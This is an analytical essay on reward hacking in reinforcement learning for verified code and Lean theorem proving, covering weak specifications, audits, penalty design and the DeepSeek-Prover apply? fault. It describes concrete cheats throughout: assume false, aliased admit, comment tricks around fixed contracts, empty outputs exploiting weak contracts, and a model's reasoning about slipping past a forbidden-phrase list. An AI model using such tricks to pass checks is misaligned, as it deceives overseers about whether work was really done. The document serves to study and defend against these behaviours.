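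Lean allows a stricter version. One task uses a variant of the Fibonacci sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The specification defines the sequence as a relation that can't be executed, so it contains no algorithm to copy. GPT-5 solved the task by writing a function that carries four consecutive values forward and proving by induction that they satisfy the relation.

A specification can reasonably contain its own algorithm when a formula is the plainest statement of what the program should do, or when a slow, obvious definition serves as the standard for a faster program, and there may be other cases. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example of the first case in *DafnyBench*, a method `Triple` whose contract requires `r == 3*x` and whose body is `r := x*3`. They regard such specifications as overdetailed because they closely resemble the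 code, though it's hard to see what else a contract for `Triple` could require.

An algorithm in the specification can also be wrong, and then a program must reproduce the error to verify. One APPS task printed by Bursuc and colleagues asks how many multiples of *k* lie between *a* and *b*. Its contract requires the result to equal `FloorDiv(b, k) - FloorDiv(a - 1, k)`, where `FloorDiv` is meant to divide and round down. For a negative number *m* it computes (*m* − *k* + 1)/*k*, which works in languages whose division rounds towards zero, but Dafny rounds so that the remainder is never negative. `FloorDiv(-2, 2)` therefore gives −2 instead of −1, and the contract requires a count of 0 for the multiples of 2 between −2 and −2, when the correct count is 1. A program that uses the supplied functions repeats this mistake, and a program that counts correctly fails to verify. The contract is still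 strong by any measure of how many outputs it allows, because it allows only one for each input.

### How common faulty specifications are

Bursuc and colleagues checked their own benchmark by hand. For each combination of language and source, they picked five successful solutions at random, at most 125 in total. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated poorly from another language.

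Some faults came from translation. In one case, a Dafny specification used functions for splitting text into lines and words without defining them. The model that translated it into Verus defined them to always return the word "dummy" and replaced the condition on valid inputs with `true`.

The 9% applies to solved tasks, and weak tasks are easier to solve, so their share of the whole benchmark is presumably lower. But the share among successes is the one that matters for training, because the reward reinforces successes. That share also depends on the model. Suppose 5% of tasks are weak and every model solves 95% of those. Weak tasks then make up 6% of successes for a strong model that solves 80% of the sound tasks, and a third for a small model that solves 10% of them. This could explain why a 7-billion-parameter model in training depended on weak contracts more than the larger models that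 Bursuc and colleagues tested.

FVAPPS, one of their Lean sources, has weaker specifications than the rest, so they report its results separately. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. According to *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, a fully automated pipeline wrote the FVAPPS specifications and no human validated them.

Curated benchmarks contain mistakes too. A task from CLEVER, a hand-curated Lean benchmark, asks for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. For an input *l* and a result *r*, the specification requires *r* to be sorted and, for every *x*,

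$$x \in r \iff \big(x \in l \;\wedge\; \text{count}(x, r) = 1\big).$$

The count is there to rule out duplicates, but in this position it also removes the requirement that elements of *l* appear in *r*. If *r* is empty, both sides are false for every *x*, so the condition holds. A model found this and returned the empty list for every input. Requiring the count to be 1 for every *x* in *l* and 0 for every other *x* would fix this.

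*DafnyBench* consists mostly of programs published on GitHub. After removing duplicates and files that failed to verify, Loughridge and colleagues had 1,112 files, of which 374, about a third, contained no `ensures` clause. They dropped those, along with files that had no assertions or invariants, which left 556.

A contract can have an `ensures` clause and still be incomplete. The paper's example of a successful solution is a binary search with two postconditions. If the result is a position in the array, the target must be there, and if the result is −1, the target must not be in the array. Neither clause covers a result of −2, so `return -2;` would satisfy the contract on every input.

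The gap is harmless in *DafnyBench* itself, where the code is fixed, but Bursuc and colleagues created 443 of their Dafny tasks by deleting the implementations from *DafnyBench* programs.

The largest count comes from Silva and colleagues, who certified 3,323 of 3,910 Dafny methods (85%) as weak by counting permitted outputs. That percentage is a misleading estimate of accidental faults because most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, whose creators asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification of each problem.

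Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 70% of the contracts labelled strong were weak. In Dafny-Synthesis, where people assigned the labels, 19 of about 185 contracts were mislabelled in the same way. Both people and models tend to overlook what a contract omits, and models seem to do so far more often.

### Cutting 2,334 tasks to 1,149

To fix this, Tan filtered the data, starting this time from all 2,334 Dafny tasks that Bursuc and colleagues had kept after their quality checks. The first run may have used tasks from before those checks. Its 618 training and 265 validation tasks add up to 883, which is the number of Dafny tasks that Bursuc and colleagues generated from APPS before the checks reduced it to 677.

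Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- faithfulness, or how well the contract matches the description in words
- leakage, or how much of the solution the contract gives away
- difficulty

A task had to score at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. Tan allowed some leakage, but the printed formula lists faithfulness twice and gives no threshold for leakage, so nobody could reproduce the filter from the thesis alone. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing.

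APPS lost the most, keeping 196 of 677 tasks (29%), while *DafnyBench* kept 66%. BigNum, a set of arithmetic tasks that Bursuc and colleagues wrote by hand, kept 81%. Their quality score had ranked the Dafny sources in almost the reverse order, with APPS first and BigNum last. That score penalises near-duplicates and placeholder values, which are weak evidence of whether a contract captures the problem.

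The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, so not all of the 1,185 discarded tasks had bad specifications. Some bad specifications probably also passed the filter. Judging faithfulness requires noticing what a contract leaves out, and the errors in the VeriEquivBench labels came from missing such omissions.

Tan then trained the 7-billion-parameter model again on the filtered tasks. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Both final values are close to 0.1, the reward for code that compiles but doesn't verify. The model may have drifted towards templates that compile but prove nothing, as Tan had already seen in the first run. If every attempt in a group earns 0.1, GRPO gets no training signal, so a model in that state would tend to stay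 there.

Tan attributes the lower scores to a stricter and more accurate reward. That probably explains part of the difference, but the second run also had harder tasks and a new answer format that required the model to return its code in JSON. The two runs also used different held-out tasks. Testing both trained models on the same clean tasks would show whether filtering produced a better model.

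### What the rise from 9.7% to 31.1% compares

The last run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and allowed up to four attempts at each filtered task. After each failure, the model received its previous program and Dafny's error messages. The reward for success on attempt *t* was 0.75^(*t*−1), so earlier successes received more, and tampering with the contract or bypassing verification now carried a penalty of 0.5.

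| Run | Model | Attempts | Score | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS tasks | 7B | 1 | Mean reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 7B | 1 | Mean reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, with feedback | 30B | Up to 4 | Share verified | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

The thesis's abstract states that training with feedback improved the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these are the final scores of two different models, the first with 7 billion parameters and the second with 30 billion. The 9.7% is also a mean reward that includes credit for compiling, not a pass rate, and a model whose programs nearly all compiled but never verified would score about the same. Tan acknowledges in the body of the thesis that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed at once.

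Only the last row compares the same model on the same measure, with a rise from 5.4% to 31.1%. This is still a large gain, but some of it came from learning the answer format. About 70% of the model's validation answers were invalid JSON at the start of training, compared with only 1–2% by the end.

The error messages gave little direct help. Of 320 validation episodes in the logs, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those succeeded on the first attempt. Only 3 of the 233 episodes that began with a failure recovered. In the training logs, more than half of the episodes that began with a failure later produced empty or nearly empty answers.

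Tan's analysis of this run concerns how the model repairs failed proofs, so it doesn't establish how many of the verified programs match their descriptions. The filter should have removed the most obviously weak specifications, such as the cowbell contract. For the remaining APPS tasks, running the original tests on the verified programs would directly check whether they match.

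## Checking that the specification is intact and nothing was assumed

A verifier accepts an edited contract or an added assumption without complaint, so a training environment has to check for both separately. Tan defines what such a check should establish. An attempt is a *strict success* if it verifies, preserves the specification and contains no forbidden construct, such as an added assume statement. The *hack rate* is the share of verifier passes that are not strict successes:

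$$\text{hack rate} = \Pr[\text{not a strict success} \mid \text{verified}].$$

Suppose 40 of 100 attempts verify, and 10 of those 40 rely on an added assumption. The pass rate is then 40%, the strict success rate is 30%, and the hack rate is 25% (10 of 40). The hack rate includes only attempts that verify, so an attempt to cheat that fails because of a syntax error doesn't change it.

The accuracy of a measured hack rate depends on the check used to detect hacks. Tan's definition protects the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, as well as parameter types, termination measures and `modifies` clauses. The check in the first training run compared only the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, so it would have recorded a strict success even if a model had narrowed a parameter from `int` to `nat`.

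### What each check misses

The table shows how four kinds of check handle cheats on the `Sort` contract from the earlier sections.

| Cheat | Matching the text of the clauses | Template with a fixed contract | Comparing parsed programs | Scanning for new escape hatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` replaces both clauses | Caught | Prevented | Caught | Missed |
| The body of `Ordered` becomes `true` | Missed | Prevented | Caught if the comparison covers definitions | Missed |
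| `assume a == [];` in the method | Missed | Missed | Missed if it counts as a proof annotation | Caught |
| A new lemma with no body | Missed | Missed if the model can add helpers | Missed if the check permits new lemmas | Caught if the scan looks for it |

The table omits prompt instructions because they don't detect anything, and they also work poorly as prevention. Ma and colleagues told their models not to change the contract, but between 10% and 45% of submissions still failed their audit before training, depending on the model's size.

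Systems that search for a proof under the verifier's guidance need more than an instruction to leave the specification intact and assume nothing. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repairs failed Verus proofs using counterexamples, concrete values that make a proof step fail. For a faulty loop invariant, the system ranks candidate repairs by how many counterexamples they eliminate. For other errors, it counts the goals that Verus can prove. An `assume(false)` in the loop body would score well on both measures, and Verus would accept the result. Yang and colleagues warn that users may mistake code that passes the verifier for code that does what they intended.

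Matching the text of the clauses is easy to implement, but it doesn't check the definitions they depend on. It can also match a clause that appears in the wrong place, such as a comment.

A template prevents direct edits to the contract because the model never returns it. In Tan's later runs, the model returned helper definitions and the main implementation in separate fields, and the environment inserted them into the file. Strelbytska and colleagues use a stricter template to test models on Verus proofs. Each file has a fixed library of definitions, a fixed problem statement and one empty proof function, and the model returns only the body of that function.

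If a template places a fixed contract between two editable regions of a Dafny file, a model could open a comment in the first region, close it in the second, and then write a new method with a weaker contract. A text match would still find every clause of the original contract, but Dafny would skip them. To rule this out, the environment has to parse the assembled file and check what the verifier will read.

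Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, use Dafny's own parser to check that a model has not changed the program it was asked to annotate. The model adds annotations to a finished program and returns the whole file. In one example it also changed the line `b := a+1` to `b := a`, which made the proof easier. Their checker strips the annotations from the returned file and requires the rest to match the original exactly. They report that the improvised checks used with DafnyBench miss such changes. Improvised text processing had also damaged the benchmark, so that 70 of its 782 stripped programs no longer compiled. Repairing them raised the share of verified programs by almost four percentage points.

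Comparing parsed programs shows that the model worked on the right problem, but the proof can still be fake. Strelbytska and colleagues use a comparison tool from *AutoVerus* that requires identical signatures, clauses, logical definitions and executable code. It ignores the bodies of proofs, since the model may prove a lemma any way it likes. A proof that consists of `admit();` therefore passes the comparison, and Verus also reports zero errors for the file.

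They added a scan for escape hatches that appear in the submission but not in the original task. Their examples show why searching for a few phrases is not enough. A model can import `admit` under another name, such as `shh`, and then call `shh()`. It can also put `assume(false)` inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands.

The verifier's own reports could replace part of such a scan. Dafny warns about assume statements unless they carry the `{:axiom}` attribute, and its `audit` command lists the unproved assumptions in a program. These reports don't show whether a contract was changed. They also list the model's assumptions together with any the task's author wrote, so an environment would have to compare reports from before and after the model's work.

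A model with access to a shell might also tamper with the checker. Strelbytska and colleagues run the proving model, a reviewing model and the checking scripts under three separate user accounts. The prover can request a merge into the main version of the proof, but only the scripts' account can perform it, after the checks pass and the reviewer approves. The scripts record each verdict in a signed log that the prover can read but not write.

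### An audit that outranks the verifier

Ma and colleagues built the most complete of these checks into a training reward. Their model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, during which it can run the verifier, execute the program, ask for an audit or submit an answer. The environment calculates the reward from its own records of the verifier's output, so the model gains nothing by claiming success.

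The audit runs on every submission and has two parts. The specification comparison extracts the signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and relevant type declarations from the submitted program and compares their parsed content with the original. The model may reformat the specification or reorder independent clauses, but the submission fails if the model weakened, strengthened, added or dropped any clause.

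This is stricter than the ordering of contracts defined earlier, which permits a stronger contract. The strictness does little harm here, because the model has no reason to improve a contract it was given. It also means the environment doesn't have to prove that one contract implies another, which a solver might fail to do.

The proof check scans for assumptions, axioms, lemmas without proofs and directives that exclude code from verification. It ignores comments and strings, and it compares the submission with the supplied program so that it accepts constructs the task's author wrote. This comparison matters for SWE-Proof, whose tasks average 0.5 declared axioms each.

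Ma and colleagues point out that the comparison checks whether the submission reproduces a known right answer, while the scan searches for a list of constructs and misses any that the list omits.

The comparison may also have a gap. Ma and colleagues write in the main text that they prepared code-generation tasks by removing the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas, but in the appendix they write that they also removed the bodies of functions. If the appendix is right, a model could sometimes write the definitions that its contract depends on. For example, given `ensures r == Fact(n)` and an empty `Fact`, it could define `Fact` as 0 and return 0, and the signatures and clauses would all still match. This can't happen in annotation repair, because the audit there also rejects changes to the supplied code.

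### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

The reward gives partial credit through an *obligation ratio*, Ω. Before an episode begins, the environment counts how many proof obligations the task has in each of the five categories introduced earlier. Let *N_c* be the count for category *c* and *e_c* the number of failures the verifier reports for the model's program. Then

$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c},$$

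where the sums cover only the categories in which the task has obligations. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. For example, if a task has three postcondition obligations and two safety obligations, a program that fails one postcondition and nothing else gets Ω = (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.78. In annotation repair, invariants have weight 1 and postconditions 0.5, because finding the invariants is the point of the task.

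Annotation repair adds *hidden probes*. The environment takes each annotation from a reference proof that the model never sees, inserts it into the model's program as an assertion and runs the verifier to check whether it can be proved. In `Find`, the linear search from the first section, one probe could assert that the key does not occur before `pos`. A model that wrote only the range invariant would fail this probe.

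The probes have to be assertions, not additional invariants. A verifier may assume a loop's invariants at the start of each iteration, so a probe inserted as an invariant would help to prove itself. Ma and colleagues tested this with programs whose own invariants were trivial. Most of the probes passed when inserted as invariants, and about a third as many passed as separate assertions. They also dropped any probe that the verifier could prove without the model's help, which removed about two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench and left most of its repair tasks with no probes.

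Fixing the counts in advance stops a model from earning credit for trivial obligations it adds, but the model can still move a failure to a place where it isn't counted. In one of the printed episodes, a model did this, apparently by accident. The task was to find the first two elements of an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first program moved inwards from both ends of the array, which works only on sorted arrays. Dafny rejected the program's invariants but still assumed them when checking the postconditions, so the postconditions passed and the program received Ω = 1. The model's last program used the right algorithm but had no invariants, and it received Ω = 0.67.

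In another episode, the model asserted a fact that Dafny couldn't prove, and Ω rose from 0.67 to 1. Dafny reports a failed assertion but then treats it as true, so a program that begins with `assert false;` might receive the maximum partial credit. The audit wouldn't flag such a program, because assertions are a normal part of a proof. The program would still fail to verify, so its score couldn't exceed 1.

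### The score and its ranges

The complete score combines the ratio with two penalties and a bonus:

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{audit failed}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof check failed}] + 2\cdot[\text{verified and proof intact}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since Ω lies between 0 and 1, the ranges follow directly.

| Submission | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact and nothing assumed | Ω + 2 | 2 to 3 |
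| Honest but unverified | Ω | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | Ω − 1 | −1 to 0 |
| No submission in the whole episode | Fixed | −1.5 |
| New assumption | Ω − 3 | −3 to −2 |
| Altered specification and new assumption | Ω − 1 − 3 | −4 to −3 |

In the third row, the program loses the bonus because it fails the audit. The paper's text makes this rule clear, but the formula omits it. Taken literally, the formula would give a program with a weakened contract and a sound proof Ω − 1 + 2, or between 1 and 2, which is more than any honest partial attempt would score. In a printed episode that confirms the rule, the model submitted an almost empty file, which Dafny verified because nothing was left to prove. With Ω = 0.4, the logged score was −0.6, whereas the literal formula would have given 1.4.

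Ma and colleagues' claim that giving no answer ranks above any dishonest attempt holds for added assumptions but not for altered specifications, which score at least −1. A weakened contract can also tie with an honest attempt that proved nothing, since both can score 0.

The penalties in the table are milder in practice because the environment keeps only the best submission of each episode. The model that submitted the almost empty file restored the program on its next turn, verified it and finished with a score of 3. That outcome seems right for an honest mistake, but the same rule lets a model submit a reasonable partial proof and then try one escape hatch after another without lowering its score. The main drawback for the model is that these attempts use up turns.

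### One group of attempts, scored twice

To see how the audit affects training, suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard task in a single GRPO group. Three are honest attempts that fail, and the fourth passes the verifier because it assumes its conclusion. The table gives each attempt's advantage when the reward is the verifier's verdict and when it is the audited score.

| Attempt | Verdict | Advantage | Audited score | Advantage |
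|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | +0.48 |
| Honest | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | +0.67 |
| Honest | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| Assumes its conclusion | 1 | +1.73 | −2 | −1.73 |

With the raw verdict, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the cheat's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. With audited scores, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 1.085, so its advantage is −1.875/1.085 = −1.73. Training now pushes the model away from the assumption about as strongly as it pushed towards it before.

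An audited *binary* reward would give all four attempts 0. The group would then have no effect on the model, so training would not discourage the cheat.

The size of the penalty has a limited effect on the cheat's advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the cheat had scored −0.1 instead of −2, its advantage would still have been −1.67. A larger penalty mainly shrinks the differences between the honest attempts' advantages. The gap between the best and worst honest attempts is 0.74 when the cheat scores −0.1, 0.18 at −2, and 0.02 at −20. Including the cheat in the group also causes training to reinforce the weakest honest attempt, which would otherwise have had an advantage of −1.22.

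How a cheat's score ranks against the other outcomes matters more. Suppose three episodes end without a submission, scoring −1.5 each, and the fourth contains an assumption. If the assumption scored −1, its advantage would be +1.73, and the model would learn that cheating is better than submitting nothing. If it scored −2, its advantage would be −1.73.

The penalty also determines how reliable the detector must be. A model that can submit only once and expects an honest attempt to earn partial credit has a higher expected reward from cheating if enough cheats escape detection. In Tan's first run, an undetected cheat earned 1, a detected one 0, and an honest program that compiled but didn't verify 0.1, so the threshold was 10%. Tan's later penalty of −0.5 raises it to 40%. Under the score of Ma and colleagues, which gives 3 for an undetected assumption, −2 for a detected one and 0.5 for an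 honest attempt, it is 50%. The thresholds fall sharply if the model can submit again, because a detected cheat then loses the model little reward.

### What the training results isolate

On the 124 held-out DafnyBench code generation tasks, success rose from 66.1% (82 tasks) to 93.5% (116 tasks) with the graded reward and to 71.0% (88 tasks) with a binary one. Ma and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on the same held-out tasks, so both trained results probably look slightly better than they are.

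The binary run used the same environment, number of training steps and audit. An attempt earned 1 only if it verified without altering the specification or assuming anything. Because both runs had the audit, comparing them measures the value of a graded score, including its penalties, over an all-or-nothing one, but provides no evidence about the value of the audit itself.

The runs also differed in the second model that helped with proofs during code generation. Ma and colleagues had trained this model, which they call the proof specialist, on annotation repair and then frozen it. The environment scored each program with the agent's own annotations and again with the specialist's, audited both versions and kept the better score. In the binary run, the specialist had itself been trained with a binary reward. This difference can't explain most of the gap, because the graded run reached 88.7%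 with no specialist.

In the paper, audit failures started at 10–45% of submissions. They fell during training in every DafnyBench run and came close to zero for the largest model. On SWE-Proof code generation they ended at 0.4%. In a later experiment, where the model also had to fix the underlying Python project, no submission failed the proof check. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stops using these shortcuts once they no longer earn reward.

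This is plausible, but the failure rate covers all submissions, not just those that verified, and it includes honest mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often the model hacks. In one repair episode, for example, the model failed the audit because it had rewritten a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Part of the decline may come from the model learning to copy its instructions accurately. The rate would also fall if a model switched to an escape hatch that the scan doesn't recognise.

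Ma and colleagues report no run with the audit switched off. Their results show that a model can learn to verify programs under an audit with few detected violations, but not how often the same model would have cheated without the audit. The AlphaVerus run without filters is the closest comparison, but it used an older model and no reinforcement learning.

### A contract that no program can meet

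The clearest example of a model using an assumption comes from a held-out evaluation early in training, at step 20. The task was a file of Dafny exercises. One method in it, `q`, takes two natural numbers, *x* and *y*, where *y* exceeds *x* by more than 2, and must return a natural number whose square lies strictly between them. For x = 4 and y = 8, no such number exists, because 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. Another method, `strange`, has the postcondition `1 == 2`.

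The model worked out that `q` was impossible. It implemented the other exercises, gave `q` the body `assume false;` and added a comment that the assumption was there to acknowledge the limitation. It then implemented `strange` by calling `q(4, 8)`, whose contradictory guarantee can be used to prove anything. Dafny accepted the file and Ω was 1. The audit rejected the assumption and found that the model had left out a method called `test0`. The score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

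On its next turn the model produced 559 lines of reasoning, which mentioned that `assume false` was on the list of forbidden phrases and raised the possibility that a differently worded assumption would pass. The model drafted a version that assumed the postcondition of `q` directly, but reached the length limit before submitting anything. Ma and colleagues cite this reasoning as the motive for setting the penalty well below the score for submitting nothing. It also shows that listing forbidden phrases in a prompt may lead a model to treat anything missing from the list as acceptable.

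Calling the first submission dishonest is a little harsh, because its comment disclosed the assumption to anyone who read the file. But the reward couldn't account for the comment, and a training environment can't safely accept a proof just because a comment discloses what it assumes.

The model could probably have earned the full bonus on the file as printed by leaving `q` alone and filling in `strange` with the same call. The task gives `q` no body and, unlike the other exercises, no placeholder asking for one. Dafny accepts a method without a body, and the scan permits constructs that the task's author supplied. Dafny would then have verified a proof that 1 equals 2, based on a contradiction in the task itself. The comments in the file suggest that this was the point of the exercise, since they ask the student to explain why Dafny accepts `strange`.

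If `q` did need a body, the honest answer would be that no correct body exists, as x = 4 and y = 8 show, but the environment had no way to submit that answer. The best honest option was to solve the other exercises and leave `q` unproved, which would score between 0 and 1 whether or not the model noticed and explained the contradiction.

Strelbytska and colleagues let their proving model declare a property false, and a second model then checks the argument. In one case, the property was that a protocol for coordinating servers never has two leaders in the same term. The prover gave a ten-step counterexample, but the second model retraced it and found that the protocol's rules did not permit the first step. The prover then proved the property in one more round. The proof was vacuous because a mistake in the published protocol meant that, with two or more servers, none could ever become a candidate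 for leader.

The case shows why a reward for answering "this is impossible" needs its own check, since a model could otherwise give that answer to avoid hard proofs. Strelbytska and colleagues say that their system still can't reliably distinguish false statements from true ones that are too difficult to prove. For a contract like that of `q`, the model could submit a lemma stating that no natural number *z* satisfies 4 < *z*² < 8, and the verifier could check it. The proof is short, because *z*² is at most 4 if *z* is at most 2, and at least 9 if *z* is at least 3. A reward for a proved impossibility would be hard to abuse, provided the same audit applied to the lemma.

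### Why the audit ignores the model's reasoning

The 559 lines of reasoning show what the model was considering more plainly than its code does, but Ma and colleagues chose not to penalise such thoughts directly. Their environment scores only the submitted program and never reads what the model writes before an action. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising reasoning which reveals cheating teaches models to hide it.

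Baker and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning of the model in training, and they lowered the reward when that reasoning showed signs of cheating. The trained model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. They therefore recommend against putting such pressure directly on a model's reasoning.

Verified programming needs a penalty on the model's reasoning less than most tasks do. A changed clause or an added assumption has to be in the file for the verifier to act on it, so a check can look for it there even if the model's reasoning shows no trace of a plan to cheat. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward also keeps the reasoning useful to researchers, who learned from it in this case that the model was looking for a gap in the list of forbidden phrases.

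## Why a fixed statement helps theorem proving, and where it does not

A Dafny or Verus file needs an integrity audit because it mixes text the model has to write with text it must not change. Theorem proving seems to keep the two apart because someone else states the theorem, the model writes only a proof, and a program checks the proof. Many researchers therefore regard a proof checker as a reward that a model can't game. Their argument depends on this separation as well as on the quality of the checker.

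### Four premises

For verified programs, Wilf and colleagues call Verus's verdict a sound reward signal and write that verification "prevents incorrect solutions from entering the self-play loop". Tan describes Lean, Dafny and Verus as "an ideal reward signal for correctness", though the same thesis later documents models exploiting weak specifications. For mathematics, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that proof assistants such as Lean permit no ambiguity, implicit assumptions or omitted details. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* a common belief that Lean benchmarks verify themselves, and argue against it.

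The argument needs four premises:

1. The checker is sound, so whatever it accepts follows from the file's assumptions.
2. The statement it checked is the one the task set.
3. The file assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms.
4. The statement says what its author meant.

Write Γ for the file's assumptions, Γ₀ for the standard axioms, and ⊢ for "proves". Each premise then supplies one step:

$$V(a)=\text{accepted} \;\overset{1}{\Rightarrow}\; \Gamma \vdash \varphi_{\text{file}} \;\overset{2}{\Rightarrow}\; \Gamma \vdash \varphi_{\text{set}} \;\overset{3}{\Rightarrow}\; \Gamma_0 \vdash \varphi_{\text{set}} \;\overset{4}{\Rightarrow}\; \Gamma_0 \vdash \varphi_{\text{intended}}.$$

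If all four steps hold, a model can earn the reward only by solving the intended problem. The word "sound" covers only the first step, which Wilf and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call Verus "sound with respect to specifications". Their notation hides the second step because it writes the verifier as v(x, y), with the specification x and the solution y as separate arguments, while a real Verus file contains both in one text. The third step is missing, since y could contain `assume(false)`.

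Soundness guarantees only that the programs the checker accepts are correct. Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues chose rejection fine-tuning over methods such as GRPO, which would push the model away from those programs.

### How Lean checks a proof

In the usual setup, the environment gives the model a theorem statement in Lean that ends with the placeholder `sorry`, and the model replaces the placeholder with a proof. Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 this way, using GRPO. At each step they took 256 theorems, sampled 32 proofs of each, and gave a proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

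The model writes *tactics*, commands such as "use induction" or "simplify". Lean's front end runs them and builds a proof term, which records every inference. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the statement. If the term passes, Lean adds the theorem to its *environment*, the collection of definitions and facts that later proofs can use. A bug in a tactic is usually harmless, because the kernel rejects the faulty term the tactic produces.

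Dafny and Verus have no such second stage. They translate the program into formulas, and when Z3 returns "unsat" they accept the result without a proof that another program could recheck. Both the translation and the solver therefore have to be correct. In return, the solver automates most of the routine proof work. Tan describes a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

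Lean also tracks the axioms that each theorem depends on. The command `#print axioms` lists them, including those inherited from lemmas in other files. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, named `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If a proof contains `sorry` anywhere, the list also includes `sorryAx`. An environment can test the third premise just by checking that the list contains only the three permitted names, so it rejects any unfamiliar axiom automatically. The scan that Ma and colleagues use for Dafny instead checks for constructs on a forbidden list.

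Lean's smaller trusted core has reduced reward hacking less than one might expect. In the Dafny and Verus experiments of Tan, Ma and colleagues, and Aggarwal and colleagues, the known cheats used documented language features or gaps in the specification, not solver faults. The best-documented case of a prover exploiting a fault in its tools comes from Lean.

### Proofs the kernel never saw

Ren and colleagues released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested both on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The larger model solved 49 of 658 problems. The smaller one, answering without written reasoning, solved 13 that the larger one missed. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat`, a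 function that converts the size of a set to a natural number.

The report's appendix prints two of these proofs. One concerns an *n* × *n* matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The theorem states that if some *a* × *b* block contains only 1s, then *ab* ≤ *n*. The proof restates the inequality using `Cardinal.toNat` and then calls `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows. The theorem is false without that condition, because a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s has *a* = *b* = *n* = 2, so *ab* = 4 > *n*.

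Lean users noticed within a day. In Jiang's forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs relied on `apply?` and established nothing substantial without it. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, then worked out why Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, had raised no objection:

- When `apply?` finds no lemma that finishes the proof, it fills the gap with an internal `sorry`. The kind it used was reserved for places where Lean had already reported an error, but `apply?` had reported none.
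- `Cardinal.toNat` brought in a type level that the theorem did not declare. (Lean sorts types into levels to avoid paradoxes.) This was an error, but Lean suppressed the message because it contained that kind of `sorry` and so looked like a repeat of an earlier complaint.
- The suppressed error still stopped Lean before it added the theorem to the environment. Lean normally warns about `sorry` during that step, so the warning never appeared either.

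Zhu and Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reduced the fault to a three-line "proof" of a contradiction:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 printed no error or warning. Morrison called this a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug, because any later attempt to use `f` fails with "unknown identifier". The kernel had never received the proof, so it had accepted nothing false, but DeepSeek's check took the absence of error messages to mean that the proof was valid.

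Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, found that compiling the file would not have exposed the fault, and neither would `lean4checker`, which reruns the kernel on a compiled file, because the file did not contain the theorem. `#print axioms` would have caught it, but only by reporting that no such theorem existed. A program for grading homework also caught it, with the message "Declaration not found in submission". Rute counted at least three affected proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. Lean 4.13.0 restored the missing messages for this pattern, and 4.20.0 fixed a variant that Zhu found.

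In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how much the trick inflated the small model's score. They used Lean 4.15.0, which does add the faulty theorem to the environment, so `sorryAx` appears among its axioms. Their usual check compiled each proof and scanned it for `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that passed. The table compares independent attempts with a tree search that breaks each theorem into subgoals.

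| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the axiom check | Solved after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With 128 attempts, more than 40% of the apparent solutions were invalid under either method. The usual check's failure is a little puzzling, because a developer of the same checking server reported in Jiang's thread that the server flagged one of the printed proofs as incomplete. The result may depend on the server's version or settings.

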